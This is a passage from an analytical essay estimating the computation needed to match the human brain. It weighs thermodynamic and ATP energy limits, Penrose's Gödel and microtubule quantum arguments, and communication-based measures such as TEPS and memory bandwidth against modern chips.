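Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that the brain erases at least one bit per useful FLOP, and probably far more. Riedel gave the example of a rock flying at someone's head. Trillions of photons reach the eyes, but the brain only has to decide which way to dodge, so it discards nearly all the information it receives. The physicist Jared Kaplan expects any computing system to erase about one bit per operation, because one can do few complicated things with a single bit before discarding it. Neurons also reset their voltage after each spike, which erases the information the voltage held.

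These arguments make it likely that the brain erases many bits. They provide less evidence about the ratio of erasures to FLOPs, which the limit depends on.

The arguments about hardware are stronger. To do the equivalent of a FLOP for less than kT ln 2, the brain would need parts that waste almost no energy. A V100 chip uses about a billion times kT ln 2 per FLOP. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, says that useful reversible computers would make today's best devices look as crude as stone tablets. Such a computer also can't use energy to force a stray part back into a known state, so its program has to work whatever state each part is in.

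Brain tissue looks poorly suited to erasing less than one bit per useful FLOP. Its working parts are large and warm, they have to boost their signals above the background noise, and they rely on diffusion, which always increases disorder. Christiano thinks a brain that erased so few bits would be qualitatively more impressive than any other biological machinery we know of.

However, Kempes and colleagues reported in 2017 that cells assemble proteins using only about ten times the Landauer limit per step, so biology can come close to the limit. Frank himself thinks that nearly reversible processes could play a part in the brain's computation, and that too little is known to rule them out.

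Carlsmith concludes that a requirement above 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is very unlikely, though he doesn't consider the method conclusive. He gives weight to the experts' confidence and to the lower figures that most other methods produce. He also observes that the hardware arguments hardly use Landauer's principle. They concern how much energy a biological mechanism needs to do something useful, and kT ln 2 has no special status there.

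This limit is too high to narrow the other estimates much. It does not exclude the estimate of about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for running Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network for every neuron. The main mechanistic range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, is so far below the limit that falling under it is only weak evidence for that range.

### What neurons actually use

Christiano prefers to count molecules of ATP. Each one releases about 25 kT, or 36 times the Landauer limit, so the brain's 20 watts could supply at most 2 × 10^20 per second. Lennie's energy budget implies a similar figure of 1.3 × 10^20 per second for the whole brain, based on the cortex consuming 3.4 × 10^21 molecules per minute and accounting for 44% of the brain's energy use. Christiano would be extremely surprised if the brain got more computing out of one molecule than engineers get out of one FLOP, and he is very willing to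 bet that it needs at least ten molecules to match one FLOP. At ten molecules per FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Known neural events use far more energy than the Landauer limit. Estimates for a spike range from 23 to about 240 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), or 8 billion to 80 billion times the limit. The low figure comes from *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*. The high figure is based on Lennie's 2.4 billion molecules of ATP per spike, which also cover the synapses that the spike reaches. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) puts a spike at 60 picojoules. Its estimate for a synaptic event is only 26 femtojoules (26 × 10^-15 joules), but that is still about 9 million times the limit.

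The synaptic figure provides a rough check on the earlier counts. If the brain used all 20 watts for synaptic events, it could afford

20 ÷ (26 × 10^-15) = 8 × 10^14 events per second

Counting only the 6.19 watts of ATP gives a limit of 2.4 × 10^14 events per second. Somewhat more spikes could arrive, because those that release no transmitter use less energy. Still, the result agrees well with the estimate of roughly 10^14 events per second, and it suggests the brain would have difficulty supplying enough energy for 10^15, the top of the usual range.

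Each of these energies gives a different limit:

| Assumed energy for the equivalent of one FLOP | Joules | Most FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10^-21 | 7 × 10^21 |
| One molecule of ATP | 10^-19 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Ten molecules of ATP | 10^-18 | 2 × 10^19 |
| A hundredth of a synaptic event | 2.6 × 10^-16 | 8 × 10^16 |
| One synaptic event | 2.6 × 10^-14 | 8 × 10^14 |

The limits lower in the table are tighter but less certain. The last two rows assume that one synaptic event is equivalent to 100 FLOPs or 1 FLOP. The mechanistic method has to estimate this same quantity, so these rows can't serve as an independent check on it. They also leave out arithmetic that happens between events. A dendrite combines its inputs through the physics of its membrane, which may use little energy but take many FLOPs to simulate.

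Measuring the energy that neurons use per bit of information can also tighten the limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues found in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum, which they took to be kT per bit. At that rate, 20 watts would support between 5 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^16 bits per second. The measurements came from the eyes of blowflies, so applying them to a whole human brain is quite speculative.

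Levy and Calvert separate the energy a neuron uses to combine its inputs, which they call computation, from the energy it uses to send signals to other neurons. In the human cortex, they assign about 0.1 watts to computation and 3.5 watts to communication. They find that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times as much energy per bit as the theoretical minimum. These figures imply only about 3 × 10^11 bits per second for the whole cortex. Sandberg gets a similar number from a simple network model in which each spike loses about one bit of information, so 10^11 neurons firing once a second would lose 10^11 bits per second.

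Neither result establishes a limit of 10^11 FLOP/s. A neuron may add up thousands of inputs to reach one yes-or-no decision, and counting the bits in its output misses those additions. Levy and Calvert's split also depends on where they draw the line between computation and communication. Someone who treats the synapse as part of the computation would draw it elsewhere.

### Brains and chips per joule

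It is tempting to compare the brain with a chip given the same power. A Rubin GPU has a peak rate of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts its power at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. At 2 kilowatts:

4 × 10^15 ÷ 2,000 = 2 × 10^12 FLOPs per joule

2 × 10^12 × 20 watts = 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s

This is how much arithmetic one chip can do on 20 watts, and it contains no information about the brain. The same calculation gives 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s for dense 4-bit arithmetic and 3.3 × 10^11 for 64-bit, and all three figures will rise as chips improve, even though brains stay the same. They are also peak rates. Real programs use additional energy for cooling and moving data, so *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^12 FLOPs per joule as a realistic figure for machine learning in 2026. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates of 20 femtojoules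 to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, about 64,000 times as much.

The popular claim that brains are far more efficient than computers usually comes from assuming how much computation the brain does and dividing by its power use. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gets 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 FLOPs per joule by dividing an assumed 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s by 20 watts. If 10^13 FLOP/s were enough, the brain would manage only 5 × 10^11 FLOPs per joule, and a chip would already be more efficient. Comparing their efficiency therefore requires knowing the brain's FLOP/s, which is the figure the comparison is supposed to provide.

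Comparing the energy used by physical events avoids this circularity, but the result still depends on how many FLOPs a synaptic event is equivalent to. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that a 16-bit FLOP uses about 150 femtojoules, roughly the energy of six synaptic events. The brain is therefore about 6 times as efficient as the chip's arithmetic units if a synaptic event is equivalent to 1 FLOP, and about 600 times as efficient if it is equivalent to 100.

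Arguments about the feasibility of AI sometimes rest on such comparisons. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's power consumption. Sandberg calculated that this corresponds to about 4 × 10^20 operations per second on typical computers of the time, more than most estimates for the brain. At an efficiency of 2 × 10^12 FLOPs per joule, that speed would take only 200 megawatts, and 10^15 FLOP/s would take 500 watts. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence would need far more energy than civilisation can supply, but concedes that assigning the brain a speed in FLOPS may be a mismeasurement.

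### Whether brains are near the limit

Most of the evidence puts neurons' energy use many orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 per bit erased, and *Information thermodynamics* (2024), a review of the physics of neural information, reaches the same conclusion. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) is an exception, putting the energy the brain uses for computing at only 1.26 times the limit. It assumes that the brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second and that each erases 128 bits. This would take at least 2.37 watts, compared with the 3 watts the paper assigns to computing and communication. Neither the operation rate nor the bit count is a measurement of what neurons do. With 8 bits per operation, the brain's energy use would be 20 times the limit.

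Sandberg's remark that synapses are "fairly computationally efficient" has a similar weakness. He compares the energy available to each synapse with the 1.2 million FLOP/s needed for a Hodgkin-Huxley simulation of it. With the correct Landauer limit, each of his 800 trillion synapses could erase about 8 million bits per second, only seven times that number. But this suggests that synapses are efficient only if all the arithmetic in the simulation is useful computation, and he notes that Izhikevich's model takes about a hundredth as much.

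Jacob Cannell made a more careful case in a 2022 LessWrong essay, arguing that kT ln 2 is the wrong standard for a practical computer. A bit stored with so little energy would flip at random, so a reliable one needs much more, and any dense machine also uses a lot of energy to move signals along its wires. By that standard, he judged the brain to be close to the physical limit. Critics on the same forum replied that his minimum for wires applies only to ordinary wiring, and that better cables or light could carry a bit the same distance with less energy. The critics have the stronger argument here, since a true physical limit must hold for every possible design. The dispute matters a great deal for how efficient future chips could become, but much less for estimating the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because both sides accept that neurons use far more than kT ln 2 per bit.

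## Judging claims that the brain computes without limit

Every method so far assumes that an ordinary computer could do the brain's tasks if it were fast enough. Carlsmith, who considers only non-quantum computers, says this assumption is widely shared but does not defend it. People who reject it make three different claims, which are easy to confuse.

Some, like Penrose, say the brain does something that no computer can do. If so, no FLOP/s figure is enough for the tasks that depend on it. Others say the brain is a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, but describing n quantum bits can take 2^n numbers, which is about 10^15 for 50 bits and 10^30 for 100. The FLOP/s figure could therefore be finite but enormous. The most modest claim is that the brain performs a huge number of ordinary operations in structures smaller than synapses. This would multiply the usual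 estimates by some factor, as counting protein molecules does.

Evidence for one claim may not support the others. For example, a quantum computer can solve only problems that an ordinary computer could also solve with enough time and memory, so finding one in the brain would not show that the brain does something uncomputable.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically. Suppose such a system includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Then there is a true statement about numbers, now called the system's Gödel sentence, that the system can't prove. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows minds are not machines, and Penrose developed the argument in books published in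 1989 and 1994. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a program can prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove. The program then corresponds to a formal system, F.
2. If F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true but F can't prove it.
3. The mathematician can see that F is consistent.
4. She can therefore establish that the Gödel sentence is true, which F can't do.
5. So the program can't prove everything she can, which contradicts the first step.

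Most of the dispute is about whether the mathematician can see that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam had already pointed out in 1960 that she can prove only that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove this too. To prove the Gödel sentence itself, she would have to show that F is consistent, which is unlikely to be possible for a program complicated enough to match a mathematician. She might not even recognise F as a description of herself.

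Humans may also be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Lucas replied that people correct contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. But a program can also correct contradictions that it detects.

Penrose responds by setting aside individual mistakes and considering only what mathematicians accept, after reflection, as beyond doubt. His 1994 book also gives a version of the argument that needs no separate proof that F is consistent. Suppose the mathematician believes that she is F and that everything she accepts as beyond doubt is true. She can then conclude that the system made by adding the assumption "I am F" to F proves only truths, so that system's Gödel sentence must be true. But the system can't prove that sentence, even though it was supposed to contain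 all her reasoning.

David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction in Penrose's argument comes from the mathematician's certainty that her own conclusions are true. Any reasoner with that certainty reaches a contradiction, whether or not she is a machine, so the argument gives no reason to think she isn't one. The logician Solomon Feferman found technical errors in Penrose's book, and also doubted that mechanically deriving theorems is a good description of how mathematicians work. A program that imitates a mathematician could guess, check and revise its conclusions as she does.

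Even a sound version of the Gödel argument would have little effect on a FLOP/s estimate. Carlsmith's tasks have finite inputs and deadlines, so in principle an enormous lookup table could perform them. The argument concerns an unlimited range of statements, and people rarely need to judge the consistency of a formal system as complicated as a brain.

### Collapse in microtubules

Penrose also needed a physical process that a computer can't reproduce. In the mid-1990s, he and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed one, which they call orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR). They reviewed the theory in *Consciousness in the universe* (2014).

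The theory concerns microtubules, hollow tubes about 24 nanometres wide that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. Their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, whose basic unit is a pair of molecules called a dimer. According to Orch OR, a dimer can enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two of its possible shapes. The two shapes put the protein's mass in slightly different places, and Penrose thinks gravity makes such a state unstable, so it eventually collapses into one shape without outside disturbance. He suggests that the outcome is not computable and that many dimers collapsing together can influence how neurons behave.

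A quantum state collapses sooner when it involves more tubulin. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński calculate that a state involving 10^9 tubulins would last 500 milliseconds. Such a state would require about 1,000 neurons if a tenth of the tubulin in each neuron took part.

A superposition can last this long only if its surroundings do not destroy it first. When a passing molecule bounces off a particle, it carries away information about the particle's position, and a superposition of distant positions quickly disappears. Physicists call this decoherence. Tegmark (1999) calculated how long decoherence would take in the brain in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*.

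He first considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions would then be both inside and outside the cell, on either side of a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick. A single collision can reveal an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, so a collision with any one of the ions is enough to destroy the superposition. For microtubules, he considered a moving electrical disturbance with a charge of about 1,000 electrons, in a superposition of two places along the tube.

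| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Neuron decoheres through collisions with ions or water | 10^-20 |
| Neuron decoheres through the electric forces of nearby ions | 10^-19 |
| Microtubule decoheres, according to Tegmark | 10^-13 |
| Microtubule decoheres, according to Hagan and colleagues | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| The same, with a protective gel around the microtubules | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |
| Orch OR collapse with 10^9 tubulins | 0.5 |

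Tegmark assumes that thought, speech and movement happen on timescales of 0.01 to 1 second, so his decoherence times are at least ten orders of magnitude too short for quantum superpositions to affect them. Changing his assumptions about neurons wouldn't lengthen these times enough to matter. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last about 10^-14 seconds.

Hagan and colleagues agree that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, but they say Tegmark's microtubule calculation describes a different model from theirs. He assumed that the superposed states were at least 24 nanometres apart, whereas Orch OR needs a separation only about the size of an atomic nucleus, some seven orders of magnitude smaller. In Tegmark's formula, that change alone would lengthen the superposition's estimated lifetime from 10^-13 seconds to about 10^-6 seconds.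 They also correct his treatment of tubulin's electric charge and object that his formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what experiments show.

These are fair objections to Tegmark's figure, but they don't make the theory work. Even 10^-4 seconds is 5,000 times shorter than the collapse time for 10^9 tubulins. A larger state would collapse sooner, but it would need 5 × 10^12 tubulins, spread over about five million neurons, to collapse within 10^-4 seconds. Its additional charges would also make decoherence faster in Tegmark's formula. Hagan and colleagues get closer to the required time by supposing that a gel of the protein actin orders the water around the microtubules. They also suggest that the cell's energy supply could counteract decoherence, much as a laser maintains an ordered state at room temperature. Both ideas need to be tested with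 measurements in living neurons.

In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but they don't accept that Tegmark ruled out every kind of quantum brain. The physicist Henry Stapp replied to Tegmark in a paper with the same title as Tegmark's, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). Stapp's theory of the mind relies on decoherence and does not use the quantum effects that quantum computers need, so it gives no reason to expect the brain to have a quantum computer's speed.

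Tegmark also argues more generally that if different patterns of firing correspond to different thoughts, any long-lived quantum system in the brain can affect thought only by interacting with neurons, which then destroy its superpositions. This is a strong objection to the idea that quantum states remain intact while guiding thought, but a quantum computer could finish a calculation before passing its result to a neuron.

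Human performance offers little support for the idea that the brain is a quantum computer. Known quantum algorithms have large advantages only on certain problems, such as finding the prime factors of large numbers, and people are very bad at factoring. A quantum computer in the brain might do something else, but supporters of the idea would have to specify what it does.

### Nuclear spins and anaesthetics

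In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher proposed a mechanism that avoids most of Tegmark's objections. A phosphorus nucleus has a spin, which makes it behave like a tiny magnet, and it interacts only weakly with surrounding electric charges. Cells split the molecule pyrophosphate into two phosphate ions, and Fisher suggested that the ions' phosphorus spins could start out entangled, or correlated in a way that no classical system can match. The phosphates could then join with calcium to form clusters called Posner molecules, which might protect the spins for as long as a day. If clusters with entangled spins entered different neurons and broke apart, they could release calcium in both and correlate their firing.

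However, in simulations published in 2023, entanglement between Posner molecules lasted less than a second, although smaller clusters might preserve it for hundreds of seconds. Fisher's proposal is easier to test than most, because swapping one isotope for another changes the nuclear spin but hardly affects the chemistry. But correlated firing is not in itself a computation, and nobody has shown that the brain uses nuclear spins for a task that would take an ordinary computer many more FLOPs.

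Anaesthetics provide a different kind of test. In 2024 Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, before exposing them to the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright. The result suggests that isoflurane works partly through microtubules, but it does not show that quantum states are involved, because microtubules also transport material inside neurons and the drug could have affected the rats in other ways.

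In another 2024 experiment, Nathan Babcock and colleagues shone ultraviolet light on purified tubulin. Assembled microtubules re-emitted a larger share of the light than separate tubulin dimers did. The team interprets this as superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together as one quantum system. If so, some quantum effects survive in microtubules at room temperature. However, such emission lasts far less than a millisecond, and the experiment did not test whether it affects a neuron.

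### Counting microtubule states

Microtubules could also add to an estimate without any quantum computing. In a 2006 lecture, Tuszynski (2006), a co-author of the reply to Tegmark, allowed each tubulin dimer four positions for its protein tails, four electronic states and two states that depend on GTP, an energy-carrying molecule similar to ATP:

4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states per dimer

32 × 13 dimers per ring × 1,250 rings = 520,000 per microtubule

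Tuszynski puts this at about 100 kilobytes per microtubule and a gigabyte per neuron, which implies 10,000 microtubules in each neuron. With 10^10 neurons, the brain has 10^19 bytes. He assumes they change about once a nanosecond:

10^19 bytes × 10^9 changes per second = 10^28 FLOP/s

Carlsmith lists Tuszynski's estimate as 10^21 FLOP/s, but Tuszynski's lecture gives 10^28. That figure is also the top of the range AI Impacts reports for published estimates. The same calculation would give 10^21 if each byte changed 100 times a second instead of a billion times.

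| Assumption | Tuszynski's value | Alternative | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^10 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 8.6 times higher |
| Tubulin dimers per neuron | 1.6 × 10^8 | 10^7, implied by Hagan and colleagues | 16 times lower |
| Bits per dimer | Apparently 32 | 5 | 6.4 times lower |
| Changes per second | 10^9 | 100 | 10 million times lower |

Tuszynski seems to have miscounted the bits. Something with 32 possible states stores five bits, because 2^5 = 32, but his figure of 100 kilobytes makes sense only if he counted each state as a bit. Still, the rate of change matters far more than the other assumptions.

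The GTP states are particularly unlikely to change that fast. One of the two GTP molecules in a dimer doesn't break down, and the other breaks down soon after the dimer joins a growing microtubule, according to *Tubulin tail solitons*. Georgiev argues in *Revisiting the microtubule based quantum models of mind* that GTP can't power computation in stable microtubules. If each of the 10^28 changes per second used the energy from one GTP molecule, about 10^-19 joules, the brain would need about a gigawatt. Even at the Landauer limit, erasing one bit per change would take 30 megawatts.

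Protein tails may well move every nanosecond, because heat constantly jostles molecules. This motion needs no power supply, but counting it as computation is the same mistake as counting every change in a protein. Tuszynski does not show that the tails' movements affect what neurons do.

### Computing with infinitely precise numbers

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that some neural networks could, in theory, solve problems that no ordinary computer can. These networks need weights with infinitely many digits. A single weight could then contain an endless list of answers, such as whether each possible computer program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved no single program can always determine. The network reads these answers from the weight one digit at a time instead of working them out.

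To read a binary digit, the network doubles the number and checks whether the result has reached 1. This also doubles any error in the number. An error of 1% of the signal's range grows to 64% after six doublings and exceeds the full range after seven. Reading the hundredth digit would require an accuracy of about one part in 10^30, but noise limits the accuracy of a neuron's membrane potential to about one part in 100. In the late 1990s, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that, with common kinds of noise, such networks can compute no more than a finite-state machine, a computer with a fixed, limited memory.

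Even without noise, a network that runs for a limited time can use only a limited number of digits, so a digital computer given those digits could perform the same computation. Hagan and colleagues mention that analogue computing might escape Penrose's argument, but note that synapses release transmitter in separate packets.

Analogue processes could still take many FLOPs to simulate, and so could dendrites. Carlsmith therefore does not rule out a requirement above 10^21 FLOP/s. His reasons also include the fine timing of signals and complex chemistry.

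### What evidence would raise the estimates

An experiment could hardly show directly that the brain does something uncomputable, because some program could produce any finite record of the brain's behaviour. The best evidence would be a well-tested physical theory with uncomputable outcomes, and proof that neurons use the process it describes.

To show that the brain is a quantum computer, researchers would have to find superpositions or entanglement in living neurons that last long enough to affect firing. They would also have to disrupt these quantum states without changing the neurons' ordinary chemistry, perhaps by swapping isotopes, and find that the animal became worse at a task. To justify a much higher FLOP/s estimate, they would then have to show that ordinary programs need far more computation to do that task.

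Showing that ordinary computation in microtubules matters would take much less evidence. A total of 10^17 FLOP/s allows about 6 million FLOP/s for each of the 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex. If each neuron has 10^7 tubulin dimers, and each dimer changes once per second in a way that takes a model one FLOP to reproduce, the total exceeds 10^17 FLOP/s. Researchers could test this by repeatedly giving a neuron the same synaptic input while altering only the state of its microtubules. If its spikes changed from one second to the next in ways that a few slowly varying settings couldn't capture, the usual estimates would be too low.

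## Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

A chip can multiply two numbers only after they reach its arithmetic units, and in a large computer they often arrive too slowly to keep those units busy. Two supercomputer tests show how much this matters. Linpack solves one huge set of equations and reuses each number many times after fetching it. HPCG fetches numbers from scattered places in memory and does little arithmetic with each. The American supercomputer El Capitan reaches 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack (Tarre, 2026, *HPE takes six of top 10 spots in supercomputer ranking*) but 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s on HPCG (TOP500, 2026, *HPCG*), less than 1% of its Linpack speed.

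The imbalance has been growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* finds that the computing speed of AI chips doubles every 2.3 years and their memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. At those rates, speed would rise about 20 times in a decade and bandwidth about 5 times. Larger machines also need disproportionately more wiring. Connecting every pair of processors takes 45 links in a machine with 10 processors and 4,950 in a machine with 100.

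AI Impacts suspects that brains face the same constraint, since axons take up much of the brain's mass and energy. If more communication weren't valuable, brains would probably have evolved to use those resources for something else. Communication between neurons is also easier to measure than computation, because spikes carry nearly all long-distance signals and can be measured without knowing what a neuron does with them.

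### Traversed edges

In computer science, a graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by links, called edges. The Graph500 benchmark builds a very large random graph and times how long a computer takes to search it. The search starts at one vertex, moves to all its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and records how it reached each one. This involves almost no arithmetic. The computer repeats the search from 64 random starting points, and its score is in traversed edges per second (TEPS).

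A brain can't run this benchmark, so AI Impacts treats neurons as vertices, synapses as edges, and each synaptic event as one traversal. It estimates that the brain has 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 synaptic events per second, which gives the same range in TEPS.

A computer that simulates every spike and connection would have to traverse at least this many edges per second. Sequoia, the supercomputer that held the record in November 2014, reached 2.4 × 10^13, which is within the range.

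To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the Graph500 and Linpack scores of the eight machines that led the Graph500 list. Some had run the graph search on only a fraction of their processor cores (6% for China's Tianhe-2), so it reduced their FLOP/s in proportion. In AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS*, the average is 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio:

1.8 × 10^13 TEPS ÷ 1.7 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s

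6.4 × 10^14 TEPS ÷ 1.7 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s

AI Impacts published a slightly lower range, 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16, because it divided by the median of 1.9 instead of the average.

AI Impacts presents the method as relatively independent of estimates based on computation. The TEPS figure doesn't depend on any assumption about what synapses compute, but it comes from the same counts of synapses and spikes as the mechanistic method. Converting TEPS to FLOPS assigns about 590 FLOPs to each synaptic event, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100. That ratio reflects how engineers balanced computation and communication in eight supercomputers and has no connection to synapses.

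### Whether the ratio holds

The ratio does not hold for newer machines. The table's scores for Fugaku and Frontier come from Graph500. NVIDIA is the source for the score of a cluster of 8,192 H100 chips in Dallas, which took first place in November 2025. The Linpack scores come from Tarre for Frontier and TOP500 (2026) for Fugaku. The H100 rows use peak speeds, and a Linpack score would give somewhat fewer FLOPs per edge in the 64-bit row.

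| Machine | TEPS | FLOP/s | FLOPs per edge | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight machines, 2014 | | | 590 | 1.1 × 10^16 to 3.8 × 10^17 |
| 8,192 H100s, 64-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 5.5 × 10^17 | 1,300 | 2.4 × 10^16 to 8.6 × 10^17 |
| Fugaku | 2.0 × 10^14 | 4.4 × 10^17 | 2,200 | 3.9 × 10^16 to 1.4 × 10^18 |
| 8,192 H100s, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 40,000 | 7 × 10^17 to 2.5 × 10^19 |
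| Frontier | 3.0 × 10^13 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 46,000 | 8 × 10^17 to 2.9 × 10^19 |

Using Frontier's ratio instead of the 2014 average makes the estimate for the brain more than 70 times as high. The two H100 rows describe the same chips running the same search, but they differ by a factor of 30 because they use different number formats.

Software changes the ratio too. An early test of the whole of Fugaku reached 1.03 × 10^14 TEPS. RIKEN (2025), the Japanese institute that runs the machine, reported about 2.04 × 10^14 from the same hardware. Fixstars' *Supercomputer “Fugaku” Achieves World No. 1 in Graph500* lists several techniques, including one for avoiding redundant searches. Once the search has reached a vertex, other edges leading to it no longer matter, so a program can skip them and still count them in its score. A brain model can't skip edges this way, because a neuron adds up all the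 spikes that reach it. A machine that scores 10^14 TEPS may therefore be unable to deliver 10^14 synaptic events per second.

AI Impacts also used the fixed ratio to forecast prices. It estimated that a billion TEPS cost $0.26 an hour, so matching the brain's range would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It assumed that TEPS would get cheaper as fast as FLOP/s, by a factor of ten every four years, which would bring the price of matching the brain below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years. At that rate, TEPS should have become more than 500 times cheaper between November 2014 and November 2025. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour per H100, the Dallas cluster provides a billion TEPS for about $0.04 an hour, which is only six or seven times cheaper. Rent includes the owner's profit and other costs that AI Impacts left out, but these can't explain most of the gap between the forecast and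 the 2025 price.

Other differences between brains and the benchmark probably matter less. The largest benchmark graphs in 2014 had about 20 times as many vertices as the brain has neurons, but they averaged only 32 edges per vertex, compared with several thousand synapses per neuron. AI Impacts argues that the total number of edges matters more than how they are distributed among vertices. A spike could also carry more information than one step of a graph search, though one AI Impacts author expected this to make less than a twofold difference.

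### Counting bits

Christiano estimates the information that axons carry. Suppose a neuron fires once per second and the receiving cell can time the spike to within a millisecond. The spike can then fall in any of 1,000 time slots, so it carries log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. The result is not very sensitive to timing precision. Microsecond precision would give a million slots, but the spike would still carry only about 20 bits. The firing rate matters more. At Lennie's average of one spike every six seconds, each spike carries 12.6 bits, so the axon carries about 2 bits per second.

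Estimates of communication also depend on how far the information travels. About 10^8 axons cross the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. At 10 bits per second each, they carry 1.25 × 10^8 bytes per second. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano allows 10^9 bytes per second for all communication across the brain. For short distances, where a neuron could reach about 10 million others, he estimates 10^11 bytes per second, roughly what 10^11 neurons would send at 10 bits per second each. Even more information moves within dendrites, but at that scale he finds it hard to separate communication from computation.

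The table compares his estimates with the published specifications of three NVIDIA chips. For a chip, "near" means its own memory and "far" means its fast links to other chips.

| | Near (bytes per second) | Far (bytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain (Christiano) | 10^11 | 10^9 |
| V100 (2017) | 10^12 | 3 × 10^11 |
| H100 (2022) | 3.4 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^11 |
| Rubin (2026) | 2.2 × 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^12 |

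Even the V100 has 10 times the brain's short-distance bandwidth and 300 times its long-distance bandwidth. Christiano suggests that someone who knew nothing else about the brain should therefore guess that it does no more computation than a V100, which performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. He reasons that if two computers match on the one quantity you can measure, your best guess is that they match on the others. He also argues that evolution and chip designers face the same trade-off between communication and computation. Splitting resources evenly between the two works well in many circumstances, because moving everything to one of them can at most double it.

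This is a weak basis for a FLOP/s estimate. Christiano himself notes that older processors did much less arithmetic per unit of communication than GPUs do, so using their ratio would give a far lower figure for the brain. The brain also doesn't seem to split its energy evenly between the two, since Levy and Calvert assign 35 times as much energy to communication as to computation in the cortex. Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly and says he hasn't vetted its estimates.

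Christiano's 10^14 FLOP/s is 100 to 4,000 times lower than the AI Impacts range, mainly because Christiano counts each spike once, while AI Impacts counts it at each of the thousands of synapses it reaches. Christiano counts it once because every synapse on the axon receives the same message. That is right for measuring information, but a computer that simulates the brain has to process the spike at every synapse.

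To process a spike arriving at a synapse, a chip must also fetch the synapse's weight from memory. At one byte per weight, 10^14 synaptic events per second require 10^14 bytes per second of memory bandwidth. That is the bandwidth of 100 V100s or about five Rubin chips, even though a single V100 can do 10^14 additions per second. The brain avoids this traffic because each weight is stored at the synapse that uses it.

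### Brains and accelerator clusters

Fast links reach only the chips in the same server or rack. Over longer distances, an H100 cluster typically relies on network connections of 400 gigabits per second per chip, or 5 × 10^10 bytes per second. The 8,192 chips in a cluster like the one in Dallas could together send about 4 × 10^14 bytes per second, which is 400,000 times Christiano's figure for long-distance communication in the brain. Measured in TEPS, however, the Dallas cluster is within the AI Impacts range for the brain, not above it.

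Much of the discrepancy comes from the benchmark's random graph. If its vertices are spread evenly over 8,192 chips, nearly every edge connects two different chips. Most of the brain's connections are short, so a simulation could place neighbouring neurons on the same chip and send far fewer messages over the network. It could also send one message per spike to each receiving chip and copy it there for the individual synapses. If a neuron has 7,000 synapses and all but 70 are on its own chip, each spike needs at most 70 network messages instead of nearly 7,000.

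Computers also have to send addresses, which axons don't need because they are physically attached to their targets. The Dallas run searched a graph of 2.2 trillion vertices, so identifying one takes 41 bits, or just over five bytes. At 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, however, a 400-gigabit network has only about one byte of capacity per edge. The program must therefore have skipped, combined or compressed most of the messages, which is another reason not to treat its score as a count of delivered spikes.

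### Ten bits per second

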